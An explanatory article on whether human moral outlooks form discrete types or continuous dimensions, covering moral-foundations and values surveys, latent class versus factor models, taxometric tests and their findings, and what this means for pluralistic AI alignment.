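# Are human moral outlooks discrete types or continuous dimensions, and why it matters for AI alignment

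## What it means to say that moral outlooks are types or dimensions

A person's moral outlook is their overall pattern of moral values and judgements, as shown by their answers to many questions. Researchers in psychology, sociology and political science describe the differences between outlooks in two main ways. Some sort people into types, such as traditionalists and libertarians. Others place everyone on the same set of scales, so that people differ only in their position on each. The disagreement is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI), but it now matters in practice because developers who want an AI system to serve people with conflicting values have to decide how the system should represent those people.

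An imaginary respondent, Anna, fills in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used survey of 30 items, and rates each item from 1 to 6. Some items concern whether killing a human being can ever be right (the care foundation), whether fair treatment should be the first principle of lawmaking (fairness), whether people should stand by relatives who have done wrong (loyalty), whether men and women have different roles in society (authority), and whether disgusting acts are wrong even when they harm nobody (purity). These examples come from the Polish version used in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*. The paper averages each person's answers into one score per foundation.

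Suppose Anna's averages are 4.8 for care, 4.7 for fairness, 3.8 for loyalty, 3.5 for authority and 2.7 for purity. A researcher could report those five numbers, or could notice that care and fairness are well above the rest and give Anna a label such as "individualist". *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* does roughly the latter with the same 30-item questionnaire, using a statistical model that assumes a fixed number of groups and estimates the typical answers of each.

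Whether moral outlooks are types or dimensions affects how to interpret Anna's score of 3.8 on loyalty. If she belongs to a type whose members typically score 3.0 and differ only by chance, the extra 0.8 is noise, and the best guess for her next answer on loyalty is 3.0. If loyalty is a continuous dimension, the 0.8 is information about Anna, and a good prediction should use it.

### Types, dimensions and indicators

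An indicator is an observed answer or score from which researchers infer something they cannot observe. Anna's reply to a single loyalty item is an indicator, and so is her loyalty average if a researcher uses the five averages in a further analysis. A type, which statisticians also call a latent class, is an unobserved group that a person either belongs to or does not, and that explains why certain answers go together. A dimension is an unobserved quantity that everyone has to some degree, such as the weight a person gives to loyalty.

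Types explain why certain answers go together if the answers are correlated across the whole population but independent within each type. Suppose 60% of people belong to type A and 40% to type B. Members of A have a 20% chance of agreeing with a statement about obedience and the same chance of agreeing with one about patriotism. For members of B, both chances are 80%. Within each type the two answers are independent, so knowing that a member of A agreed with one statement doesn't help a researcher predict their answer to the other.

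In the population as a whole, 44% agree with each statement. If the answers were independent, about 19% would agree with both, but 28% do (0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64). The correlation comes entirely from hidden group membership, because anyone who agrees with one statement is probably a member of B.

A dimension can also explain why the two answers are correlated. The more weight people put on holding the group together, the more likely they are to agree with each statement, and among people who give it exactly the same weight, the two answers are again independent.

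### Three claims about moral types

"There are moral types" can be a claim about hidden structure, that people fall into separate groups whose boundaries researchers discover rather than choose. It can be a claim about usefulness, that a handful of groups sums up people's answers well enough for some purpose. Or it can be a claim about identity, that people think of themselves as members of a group. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the other two are false.

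Suppose one person in 200 has no moral response to disgust because of an inherited difference, while everyone else's response varies by degree. The people without the response would be a real type, though they might never have noticed that they had anything in common. The type would be nearly useless for summarizing the population, because the other 199 people would all fall into the same category.

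Groups can be useful without being real, as clothing sizes show. Bodies vary continuously, with no natural gap between a medium and a large, yet shops manage well with a few sizes. Shalom Schwartz's division of human values into ten is a close parallel in moral psychology. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) repeats his 1992 statement that the "theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and likens the arrangement of values to the continuum of colours. On this view, one partition is better justified than another if it better helps researchers explain and predict. Schwartz divided values, not people, but the same reasoning applies to people's outlooks. A researcher could divide a continuum of outlooks into five groups and find them useful while admitting that the cuts are arbitrary.

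Many Americans identify as liberal or conservative, and these labels matter socially whether or not they reflect distinct underlying types. Across four studies, *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) found that liberals endorsed care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, whereas conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Two distinct types would produce this difference in averages, but so would a population that varies by degree on every foundation, if people towards one end tend to call themselves liberal and people towards the other end conservative. The labels can also describe people's views poorly. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) mentions Americans who are economically conservative but socially liberal, and who take merit into account while caring about reducing inequality.

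The three claims can all be true at once. A closed religious community with its own moral code, which its members know and outsiders reject, might come close to satisfying all three.

### Mixed possibilities

Moral outlooks need not be only types or only dimensions. *Kinds versus continua* (2016), a review of statistical models for psychiatric conditions, concludes that the two hypotheses could both be true or both be false. There seems to be no reason why morality should be simpler.

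People may belong to types but differ by degree within them. For example, a population might divide into those who treat purity as a moral matter and those who do not, with some people in the first group caring far more about it than others. Factor mixture models, which the review covers, can describe this by giving each person both a type and a position within it. Grade-of-membership models instead let a person belong partly to several types, so Anna might be 70% one type and 30% another. The review also discusses approaches in which the same attribute is continuous for some people and categorical for others.

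People may also bunch along a single dimension. Suppose most people's weight on authority lies near 2 or near 5, with fewer in between. A chart of the scores would have two humps, as if there were two types. But if a person at 3.5 gives authority a middling weight, and judges accordingly, there is still only one scale, with people spread unevenly along it. If there were instead two types with no variation inside them, nobody would be in the middle, and a score of 3.5 would only mean that the researcher could not yet tell which type the person belonged to. Statistical tests try to distinguish these two cases, which people cannot do reliably by looking at a chart.

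### Two measures of moral outlook

Much of the evidence comes from two families of questionnaire. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire grew out of Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph's 2004 theory that cultures build their different moralities on a small set of shared intuitions. Atari and colleagues describe two parts of the original version. In one, people rate how relevant various concerns are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Atari and colleagues also used data from 25 populations to develop a second version, the MFQ-2, which has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with contribution).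 Someone who scores low on proportionality does not necessarily care about equality, so Anna's single 4.7 for fairness may combine two quite different commitments.

Schwartz's questionnaires are broader, because they measure the goals that guide people's lives, many of which are not moral in a narrow sense. His ten basic values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change to conservation (order, self-restriction and preservation of the past), and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). Schwartz (2022) describes each person's values as an ordered system of priorities, so people differ mainly in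 how they rank the values. The 2012 revision divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the current questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups.

Both instruments return scores by design, so the scores are not evidence that people differ by degree. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire would give Anna five numbers even if the population consisted of three sharply separate types. Schwartz's continuum does not show that people differ by degree either. It implies that security shades into conformity, which could be true even if everyone's priorities sat at one of three points on the circle.

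Measurement problems with the moral foundations scales are another reason for care. Atari and colleagues report that the original version's five-score structure falls short of conventional standards of fit, and that people in different countries respond in different patterns, which makes it unsafe to compare scores between countries. These problems do not count in favour of types. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, obtained a good fit in samples totalling 11,496 people by increasing the number of dimensions from five to seven.

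How the foundations group together affects which labels a researcher can defend. Anna's label, "individualist", relies on the division between individualizing and binding foundations. Zakharin and Bates found support for that division, but Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, analysed MFQ-2 answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and found only weak support for it, with stronger support for six separate foundations. Their convenience sample came from one university, so it is weak evidence about Ghana as a whole. Validation elsewhere is still under way. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, have so far published a protocol for testing a German version on about 1,200 people.

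### Pluralistic alignment and its three aims

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. To pursue it, developers of language models often collect people's choices between alternative responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the response people will prefer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that such methods fit a system to the average preference and treat disagreement as noise. They argue for pluralistic alignment, the design of systems that represent differing human values, and distinguish three aims a developer might have. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

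Under **Overton pluralism**, a system should present every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They call the set of reasonable answers a window, after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question about car-free streets, the window might contain expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access.

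To find the window, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and identifying clusters of similar answers. Someone then has to decide how far apart two answers must be to count as different views. If opinion comes in three distinct types, the list should have three entries. If people differ by degree over how many streets to close, the designer has to choose whether to list three views, six, or some other number. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring what share of the views people support appears in the system's answer, and what share of the views in the answer people support. Both figures depend on how the designer draws up the list.

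**Steerable pluralism** means that a system should answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects a requested attribute, which may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. For example, a user might ask for an answer on car-free streets that gives priority to people with limited mobility. Anna could use a type, by asking for advice suited to an "individualist", or dimensions, by supplying her five scores, including 3.8 for loyalty. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can stereotype people and flatten complex perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani caution that when a system infers groupings from data, a component that predicts people's choices well may not correspond to any stable value, community or social group.

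**Distributional pluralism** means that a system gives each view as often as people in a population hold it. If 50% of a city's residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, a system that answers the question many times should give those answers in the same proportions. Sorensen and colleagues present initial evidence that standard alignment procedures make models worse at this.

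A developer can match frequencies by copying survey results only for questions that someone has already asked. For a new question, the developer has to predict the share of people who would give each answer from other things they know about the population. That requires some model of how people differ, meaning which answers go together in which people.

A model can also predict the overall figure correctly while being wrong about every group. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The model's overall figure of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A developer can detect this error only by dividing the population, and finer divisions leave fewer respondents for estimating each group's views.

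## Why the same survey answers can fit both types and dimensions

Researchers looking for the structure behind a questionnaire usually start with the correlations between answers, but they cannot tell from correlations alone whether people fall into types or vary by degree. A model with two types implies the same pattern of correlations as a model with one continuous dimension, and in general K types match K − 1 dimensions. The usual references for this result are David Bartholomew's textbook *Latent Variable Models and Factor Analysis* (1987) and a 1994 chapter by Molenaar and von Eye, *On the arbitrary nature of latent variables*. Halpin, Dolan and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model*, treat the result as well known and ask what changes when a researcher uses information in the data beyond the correlations.

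### Why K types look like K − 1 dimensions

The standard statistical model for dimensions is factor analysis. It treats each answer as a contribution from one or more continuous factors plus noise that no other answer shares. An answer's loading measures how strongly it is linked to a factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two answers is the product of their loadings.

In a model with types, answers are independent within each type, so every correlation comes from differences between the types' average answers. Each type can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its average answers to each question. Two points always lie on a line, three on a plane, and K in a space of K − 1 dimensions, however many questions there are. A model with K − 1 factors can spread people out in the same directions.

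Suppose type k makes up a share π<sub>k</sub> of the population, and its average answer to question i differs from the population average by d<sub>ik</sub>. The covariance between answers i and j (their correlation before rescaling) is then the sum over types of π<sub>k</sub> × d<sub>ik</sub> × d<sub>jk</sub>. With uncorrelated, standardized factors, the covariance is the sum over factors of λ<sub>im</sub> × λ<sub>jm</sub>, where λ<sub>im</sub> is the loading of answer i on factor m. For any question, the differences weighted by the types' shares must add up to zero, so the last type's differences follow from the others. The first sum, over K types, can therefore be rewritten as the second with K − 1 factors.

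The translation also works in reverse. A researcher can replace a single factor with two equally common types, one a standard deviation above the average and the other a standard deviation below, without changing any correlation.

A good fit therefore doesn't show whether moral outlooks are types or dimensions. Zakharin and Bates fitted moral foundations data well with seven dimensions, but eight suitably placed types would imply the same correlations. Models with types have the same problem. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* notes that a latent class model can fit data from a construct that is not categorical, because a continuous factor model may fit the same data. In *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018) used latent class analysis to sort children by their ideas about physical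 phenomena. Theory had led them to expect at least two distinct classes, but a separate test for types on the same data gave ambiguous results.

### An example with 20 questions

Suppose a researcher asks people 20 yes-or-no questions about respect for authority. Half the people belong to a type that says yes to each question with probability 0.8, and the other half belong to a type that says yes with probability 0.2, so half the answers to each question are yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, each answer has a variance of 0.25. Each type's average lies 0.3 from the population average, so the covariance between any two answers is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the correlation is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. A one-factor model with a loading of 0.6 for every answer gives the same correlation, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

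In a population with no types, the weight people give to authority could follow a bell curve, and their chance of saying yes could rise smoothly with it. The chance is 50% for someone at the average, about 86% at one standard deviation above it, and about 98% at two. Any two answers again correlate at 0.36. The number of yeses per person also has the same average and spread as before, because both depend only on how often people say yes to each question and how strongly each pair of answers correlates.

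| | Two types | One dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two answers | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average number of yeses | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Shape of the distribution | Humps at 4 and 16 | Nearly flat |
| People with 8 to 12 yeses | 3% | 22% |
| Chance of another yes after 7 in 10 | 80% | 67% |
| Chance of another yes after 10 in 10 | 80% | 92% |

With two types, hardly anyone has a total near the middle, while with one dimension, every total from 0 to 20 is about equally common. The totals are spread roughly evenly even though the weights follow a bell curve, because the questions are so closely related that someone well above the average weight agrees with nearly all of them and someone well below it rejects nearly all.

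The last two rows concern prediction. Suppose two people have answered ten of the questions, and one said yes seven times and the other ten times. If there are two types, both people almost certainly belong to the type that favours authority, and the best forecast for each is an 80% chance of another yes, because the difference between seven and ten is luck. If there is one dimension, the person with ten yeses probably gives authority more weight, and the forecasts should differ by about 25 percentage points. The same choice arises in deciding whether Anna's 3.8 for loyalty is noise or information, but here a researcher can check the answer by asking an eleventh question.

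### Why counting humps is unreliable

The two humps disappear if the types are less extreme. If members of one type say yes with probability 0.6 and members of the other with probability 0.4, the types are as real as before, but the correlation between answers falls to 0.04. The totals form a single hump that peaks at 10, although the typical totals of the two types are 12 and 8.

With 100 questions of the same kind, a chart would show two clear humps again, because the types would average 60 and 40 yeses and chance would blur that difference much less. The number of humps therefore depends partly on the length of the questionnaire, so a single hump does not rule out types.

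Two humps don't prove that types exist either, since people can cluster at two places on one scale. Very similar questions can also produce two humps even when people don't cluster. If the 20 answers correlated at 0.6 rather than 0.36, more than half the population would give either 0 to 2 yeses or 18 to 20, even if their weights followed a bell curve. A researcher who saw only the chart of those totals might well report a society split into authoritarians and anti-authoritarians.

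Some formal tests use the shape of the scores anyway. *Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) describes one that estimates each person's position on a single factor and plots the results. The textbook pattern is two humps for types and one for a dimension. Real questionnaires depart from the textbook conditions, so researchers now compare the plot with plots of data simulated to resemble their own sample.

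### How skewed scores create extra types

Latent profile models usually assume that scores within each type follow a bell curve. If scores across the whole population don't follow one, adding types can often make the model fit better, even if the population has no distinct types.

Suppose the weight people give to care varies continuously, with most people near 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 and a long tail reaching down to 2. A single bell curve fits badly because the data are skewed. Combining a large, narrow curve near 5 with a small, wide one near 4 fits much more closely. The usual criterion for choosing between models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), favors better fit but penalizes extra parameters. With a big enough sample, the gain in fit outweighs the penalty, and the software reports a high-care majority and a low-care minority.

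Several bell curves can together describe an irregularly shaped distribution, but researchers can go wrong when they treat each curve as a group of people. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* describes how researchers who sort people by their change over time use the same fit statistics whether they are describing a distribution's shape or looking for groups, and so extract too many classes and give meaning to spurious ones. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) also discuss how researchers often want to interpret classes as literal subpopulations, although on one reading of these models the classes are only points that approximate a smooth distribution, much as the bars of a histogram do.

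*Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) uses mixtures of bell curves to approximate the distributions of personality traits, and then examines the people assigned to each curve. For conscientiousness, there are three clusters, with average responses of about 4.0, 3.4 and 3.1 on a five-point scale. The paper takes these differences as evidence that the clusters are more than artefacts of the approximation, but cutting any continuum into high, middle and low parts would also produce groups with different averages, so the averages do not help to decide between types and a dimension.

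A bell-shaped dimension can also produce extra types. Halpin and colleagues found that if the data come from one such dimension, a two-class model fitted to the full distribution underestimates the covariances between answers. Researchers then have a reason to add a third class, and perhaps a fourth, to explain the remaining correlations. The likely result is groups that score low, middling or high on everything, so moral profiles like these are a reason to suspect a single dimension. Profiles that cross, with one group higher on care and another higher on loyalty, are stronger evidence against a single dimension, but two dimensions could produce them just as well as types could.

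### How coarse answer scales distort the count

Most surveys offer a few answer options rather than a continuous scale. Haslbeck, Vermunt and Waldorp (2022), in *The impact of ordinal scales on Gaussian mixture recovery*, tested how this affects the estimated number of groups. They simulated populations with two, three or four real groups, measured on two to ten variables, and rounded the scores into two to twelve categories. They fitted mixtures of bell curves to the rounded scores and used the BIC to choose the number of groups.

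With only two variables, the results were poor. In one example with two clearly separated groups, the method correctly found two groups from continuous scores, but it reported five when the scores were rounded into 12 categories and even more when they were rounded into five categories. Rounding puts many people at the same few points on a grid, and the model can improve its fit by placing a group at one of those points. With just two categories, the method reported a single group.

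More variables and finer scales largely solved the problem. In samples of 10,000, the method found the correct number of groups about 97% of the time with ten variables and five categories, or with four variables and 12 categories. Accuracy fell in samples of 1,000, especially when the groups overlapped. Even when the number of groups was right, the estimated group averages were off by about 0.15, while the true averages ranged from roughly −0.5 to 1.5. Larger samples did not reduce this error.

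These simulations always contained real groups, so they show that an analysis can miscount groups, not that it can find types where none exist. They do suggest that a researcher should prefer Anna's five foundation averages to a handful of single items. Each average combines six answers on a six-point scale and can take 31 values, though averaging does not correct skew.

### Models that combine types and dimensions

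Factor mixture models give each person both a type and a position within it. If everyone within a type has the same position, the model reduces to a class model, and if there is only one type, it reduces to ordinary factor analysis. A researcher can therefore fit all three models to the same answers and check whether the types, the factors or both improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

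The meaning of a person's score within a type depends on how the researcher sets up the model. *Why not both?*, a discussion of how to classify bilingual speakers, explains that the continuous score may be comparable across all participants or only among members of the same category. In a model of moral outlooks, if loyalty scores are comparable only within a type, nobody can say whether Anna, who scores 3.8, values loyalty more than someone of another type who also scores 3.8.

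The types in a hybrid model can also be just crowded regions of a continuous space. *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems* places people along three continuous dimensions and uses types to mark where they concentrate. The study allowed at most nine types and excluded solutions in which any type held less than 5% of the sample. Those limits are sensible, but they would exclude a real type that was rare, such as the one person in 200 with no moral response to disgust.

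Hybrid models can also mistake a skewed dimension for types. To check for this, McCrea (2012) fitted mental health data with a model that replaces the usual bell-shaped factor with a series of classes at fixed positions along one line. This model can match almost any shape of distribution along a single dimension. It fitted no better than the standard factor model, whereas hybrids with two or three classes fitted much better. McCrea concluded that the hybrids' classes were probably not just making up for a badly shaped factor, but also considered another explanation for their better fit, that the factor model assumes too simple a link between the factor and people's answers.

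### Evidence that can tell types from dimensions

Comparing rival models on the same data is much more informative than showing that one of them fits well. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, simulated 200 respondents who belonged to four unordered classes. A one-factor model fitted these data almost perfectly, which can happen when the classes' averages lie close to a single line. When the researchers compared it with class models, the fit statistics favoured the four-class model, which put 98% of the respondents in the right class.

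They then gave 548 people a personality scale made of invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington". One factor again fitted almost perfectly, but the comparison favoured three classes. One resembled people who choose the midpoint whatever the question, another people who tend to disagree, and the third people who answer more or less at random. The classes reflected real differences between respondents, but these had nothing to do with personality. A moral survey could similarly produce a group of "moderates" who had ticked the middle box just to finish the survey.

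Direct comparison works because class models use information that factor models don't. Sterba (2016), in *Cautions on the Use of Multiple Imputation*, citing Molenaar and von Eye, explains that only class models use skew (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). Types that are further apart distort the overall distribution more, which makes them easier to detect.

Sterba used simulations to measure how often the comparison succeeds. Each sample had 500 toddlers, 80% with a typical temperament and 20% with an expressive one, scored on three indicators. With 15% of the scores missing, the BIC selected the correct two-class model in 77% of samples when the types were moderately separated and in all of them when the types were far apart. With 35% missing, the rates fell to 53% and almost 100%.

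Routine data cleaning can erase this evidence. Many researchers fill in missing scores with plausible values drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, which makes the completed data look more bell-shaped than the population is. Sterba did this to samples with moderately separated types and 35% of the scores missing. The comparison wrongly selected a continuous factor in 76% of the samples and selected the true model in only 20%. A finding that moral outlooks are dimensional could arise the same way.

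Lubke and Miller argue in *Does nature have joints worth carving?* that whether a study finds types or dimensions also depends on the characteristics of its sample and its questions, including how common a symptom is among the people studied. A researcher who recruited half a sample from a conservative church and half from a progressive campaign group would probably find two moral types, whatever the structure of the wider population.

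Researchers can also test each model by fitting it to some of the answers and checking how well it predicts the rest, as with the eleventh question in the example. This helps rule out types that only fit quirks of one sample. The test is best at telling types from a dimension when the model has few types. Ten types spaced along a line will predict almost as well as the line itself, but they are then hardly an alternative to a dimension.

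All these checks use answers that people gave at one time. *Kinds versus continua* recommends also measuring the same people repeatedly and running experiments. Someone who moves from one moral type to another should change many answers at about the same time, while someone moving along a dimension could change in small steps. An experiment might strengthen the case for loyalty little by little and record whether people's judgements shift gradually or suddenly.

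## How a test for hidden types works, and what it has found about personality

Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, conjectured that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a hidden type, meaning that a person either has the vulnerability or does not. From the 1960s, he and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to test such conjectures. They named it after "taxon", their word for a non-arbitrary type. Psychologists have since applied the method to more than 100 traits, disorders and habits, and the results give a fair idea of how often people differ in kind rather than by degree.

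Types and dimensions can produce the same correlations across a whole sample. Taxometric procedures distinguish them by measuring how the relationship between indicators changes from one part of the sample to another.

### Sorting people into slices

The MAXCOV (maximum covariance) procedure uses three indicators. Suppose a researcher has scores for purity, loyalty and authority from several thousand people. The researcher sorts the people by purity, cuts the sorted list into slices, and calculates the covariance between loyalty and authority within each slice.

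Suppose also that the population contains a type, the traditionalists. They average 5 on both loyalty and authority, everyone else averages 3 on both, and the two scores are independent within each group. Traditionalists also tend to score higher on purity, so they make up almost none of the bottom slice and almost all of the top slice. The covariance is close to zero in both slices, because nearly everyone in each slice belongs to the same group. In a slice where half the people are traditionalists, the average on each score is 4. Traditionalists are on average 1 point above that on both scores, and the others are 1 point below, so the covariance is 1.

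The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let p be the share of traditionalists in a slice, and let D<sub>L</sub> and D<sub>A</sub> be the differences between the two groups' averages on loyalty and authority. Traditionalists lie (1 − p) × D above the slice's average on each score, and the others lie p × D below it. Multiplying the two deviations and averaging over everyone in the slice gives

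covariance = p(1 − p)² D<sub>L</sub>D<sub>A</sub> + (1 − p)p² D<sub>L</sub>D<sub>A</sub> = p(1 − p) D<sub>L</sub>D<sub>A</sub>

| Traditionalists in the slice | Covariance of loyalty and authority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 |

The covariances therefore peak at the slice that is half traditionalists. If the type is rare, that slice is near the top of the list, so the peak is near the right-hand edge of the chart.

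If the underlying trait is a dimension, the chart should be flat. Suppose purity, loyalty and authority all reflect the weight people give to tradition, each with a loading of 0.6. People in the same purity slice still differ somewhat in that weight, because purity is an imperfect measure of it. In the standard factor model, the weight varies equally within every slice, so with standardized scores the covariance between loyalty and authority is about 0.23 in each slice, compared with 0.36 in the whole sample.

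In real data, the curve can rise to the right much as it would for a rare type, even when people differ only by degree. This happens when most people give the lowest possible answers. Scores in the bottom slices then hardly vary, so their covariance is close to zero. In higher slices, scores have more room to vary, so the covariance grows.

### Two other procedures

MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut) needs only two indicators. The researcher ranks people by their scores on one, moves a cut along the ranking, and at each position subtracts the average score on the other indicator below the cut from the average above it.

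Suppose 40 people in a sample of 100 are traditionalists, and they have the 40 highest purity scores. Their average for loyalty is again 5, and everyone else's is 3. With the cut below the top 20 people, the difference is 1.5, because the 80 people below it include 20 traditionalists and average 3.5. The difference rises to 2 with the cut below the top 40 and falls to 1 with the cut below the top 80, so the curve peaks at the boundary between the groups.

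A dimension gives a bowl-shaped curve instead, because a cut near either end compares a few extreme people with everyone else. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap in average scores between the top 5% and the rest is about a third larger than between the top half and the bottom half.

In L-Mode, researchers look for two humps in the distribution of people's scores on a single factor. MAXEIG, a close relative of MAXCOV, can handle more indicators at once and uses overlapping slices. MAXCOV and MAXEIG give such similar results that researchers should not count them as separate evidence.

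Meehl trusted a result if several different procedures agreed, ideally with different measures and samples, instead of using significance tests. But researchers had to judge each curve by eye, comparing it with textbook curves from idealized data that rarely resembled their own. Ruscio and Wang think this gave confirmation bias an outsized role in the early research.

### Comparing the curves with simulated data

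In 2007 Ruscio and two colleagues replaced the textbook curves with simulations made to match each sample. The researcher generates two large artificial populations with the same score distributions and correlations as the real data. One consists of a type and everyone outside it, while in the other people differ only by degree. The researcher then draws samples, typically 100 from each population, each the size of the real sample, and runs the same procedures on them. If skewed scores alone make the real curve rise to the right, the curves from the population where people differ only by degree should rise too.

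The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) summarizes the result:

CCFI = distance from the dimensional curve / (distance from the dimensional curve + distance from the type curve)

If the real curve lies 0.03 from the average dimensional curve and 0.07 from the average type curve, the index is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30. Researchers usually average the index over several procedures. They read a value below 0.45 as evidence for a dimension, a value above 0.55 as evidence for a type, and anything between as ambiguous.

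In a test on 100,000 simulated data sets, half with types and half with dimensions, the averaged index gave a clear result 94.8% of the time and distinguished the two structures with 99.4% accuracy. Ruscio and Wang say researchers can avoid most of the remaining errors by treating values from 0.40 to 0.60 as ambiguous, though they will then draw fewer conclusions.

To simulate a type, the researcher has to assume how common it is. A newer version of the method, the CCFI profile, repeats the comparison for 39 possible sizes, from 2.5% to 97.5% of the population. If there is a type, the index should be highest near its true size.

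Not every survey is suitable. Ruscio and Wang list these requirements:

- at least 300 people, of whom at least 50, and at least 10%, belong to the supposed type
- at least two indicators, each with four or more ordered values
- a difference of at least 1.25 standard deviations between the supposed groups on each indicator
- correlations of no more than 0.30 between indicators within each group.

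Especially good data on one requirement can make up for a shortfall on another. Before starting, the researcher also has to sort people into provisional groups, both to check the last two requirements and to simulate the type. The researcher need not believe these groups are real types, and if the result favours a dimension, they were just a convenient way to divide it.

### What the tests have found

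In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) searched for every taxometric study that peer-reviewed journals had published or accepted by the start of 2020. They collected 502 findings from 279 articles, counting each conclusion about one characteristic in one sample as a finding. They then combined the 317 findings that used the CCFI, which came from 183 articles, in a meta-analysis that allowed for the similarity between findings from the same article.

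The average index was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. About 76% of the findings clearly favoured dimensions, 16.7% clearly favoured types, and the rest were ambiguous. Haslam and colleagues divided the findings into 17 domains. Eleven concerned mental disorders, five concerned normal psychological differences, and one was a mixed category that included handedness and diabetes. No domain clearly supported types. Five domains, including eating disorders and substance use, had averages just above 0.5, but their confidence intervals all included 0.5. The average was 0.36 for normal differences and 0.42 for mental disorders, a gap that was not statistically significant.

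Support for types was much more common among the 185 findings from studies that did not use the index, at 57.8%. Some of this gap could reflect differences in subject matter, but it persisted when Haslam and colleagues controlled for domain. The gap also appears within research on schizotypy, the personality pattern that Meehl linked to schizophrenia. Researchers reported a type in 29 of 33 findings without the index, but in only one of 11 findings with it.

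Personality research shows the same reversal. Nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality found a type. By mid-2018 there were 194 findings, on subjects including the major personality traits, attachment styles and personality disorders. Researchers reported types in 60 of the 92 findings made without simulated comparisons (65%), but in only four of the 102 made with them (4%). Two of those four concerned male and female homosexuality, which few psychologists would call a personality trait. The other two concerned antisocial personality disorder and schizotypy, and most other findings on the same subjects contradicted them.

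The newer results are more credible because the index shows no significant bias towards either answer in simulations. When researchers judge by eye, by contrast, skewed scores can make a dimension look like a type. Haslam and colleagues found evidence against the objection that the newer studies miss rare types because their samples include too few people of those types. Larger samples gave slightly more dimensional results, and the average index for mental disorders was almost the same in clinical samples (0.401) as in community samples (0.410), although people with a disorder are much more common in clinics.

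These are good replies for mental disorders, but they are less reassuring for moral outlooks. Researchers can recruit people with depression from a clinic, but nobody knows where to recruit members of an undiscovered moral type.

### Possible exceptions

To find the most plausible types, Haslam and colleagues looked for characteristics where at least two research groups had found a type and most findings using the index also supported one. Six psychological characteristics qualified: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. Biological sex also qualified, which suggests the method can detect a well-established category.

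The evidence for most of the six is thin. In most cases only one further study had replicated the result, and for pedophilia the findings favoured a type by just four to three. Newer studies have not strengthened the case for suicide risk. *Sex differences in the latent structure of suicide risk*, a 2026 study of outpatients with mood disorders, used indicators of the motivation behind suicidal behaviour. It obtained an index of 0.49 for men, which is ambiguous, and 0.31 for women, which indicates a dimension. *Persistently ambiguous*, also from 2026, tested suicidal ideation with two questionnaires and could not determine whether it is a type or a dimension.

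Haslam and colleagues point out that most of the candidates involve a particular behaviour, attraction or belief, and that several resemble addictions. They speculate that such types come from learning, as experience pushes people towards one pattern or another, rather than from a distinct biological cause. Meehl had similarly written in 1992 of types that the environment moulds. But patterns that resemble addictions aren't always types. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (2025) found that the symptoms vary along a dimension among German adolescents.

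If learning can produce types, morality is a reasonable place to look for them. A community that teaches a complete moral code and punishes dissent might leave few people halfway between accepting and rejecting the code.

### Traits close to morality

**Religious fundamentalism** is the closest taxometric research has come to finding a moral type. Beller and Kröger (2017) tested it in two samples of young people, one from Egypt and one from Saudi Arabia. Haslam and colleagues report that the index favoured a type in both samples, but they left fundamentalism off their list of plausible types because both results came from a single article and no other group had replicated them.

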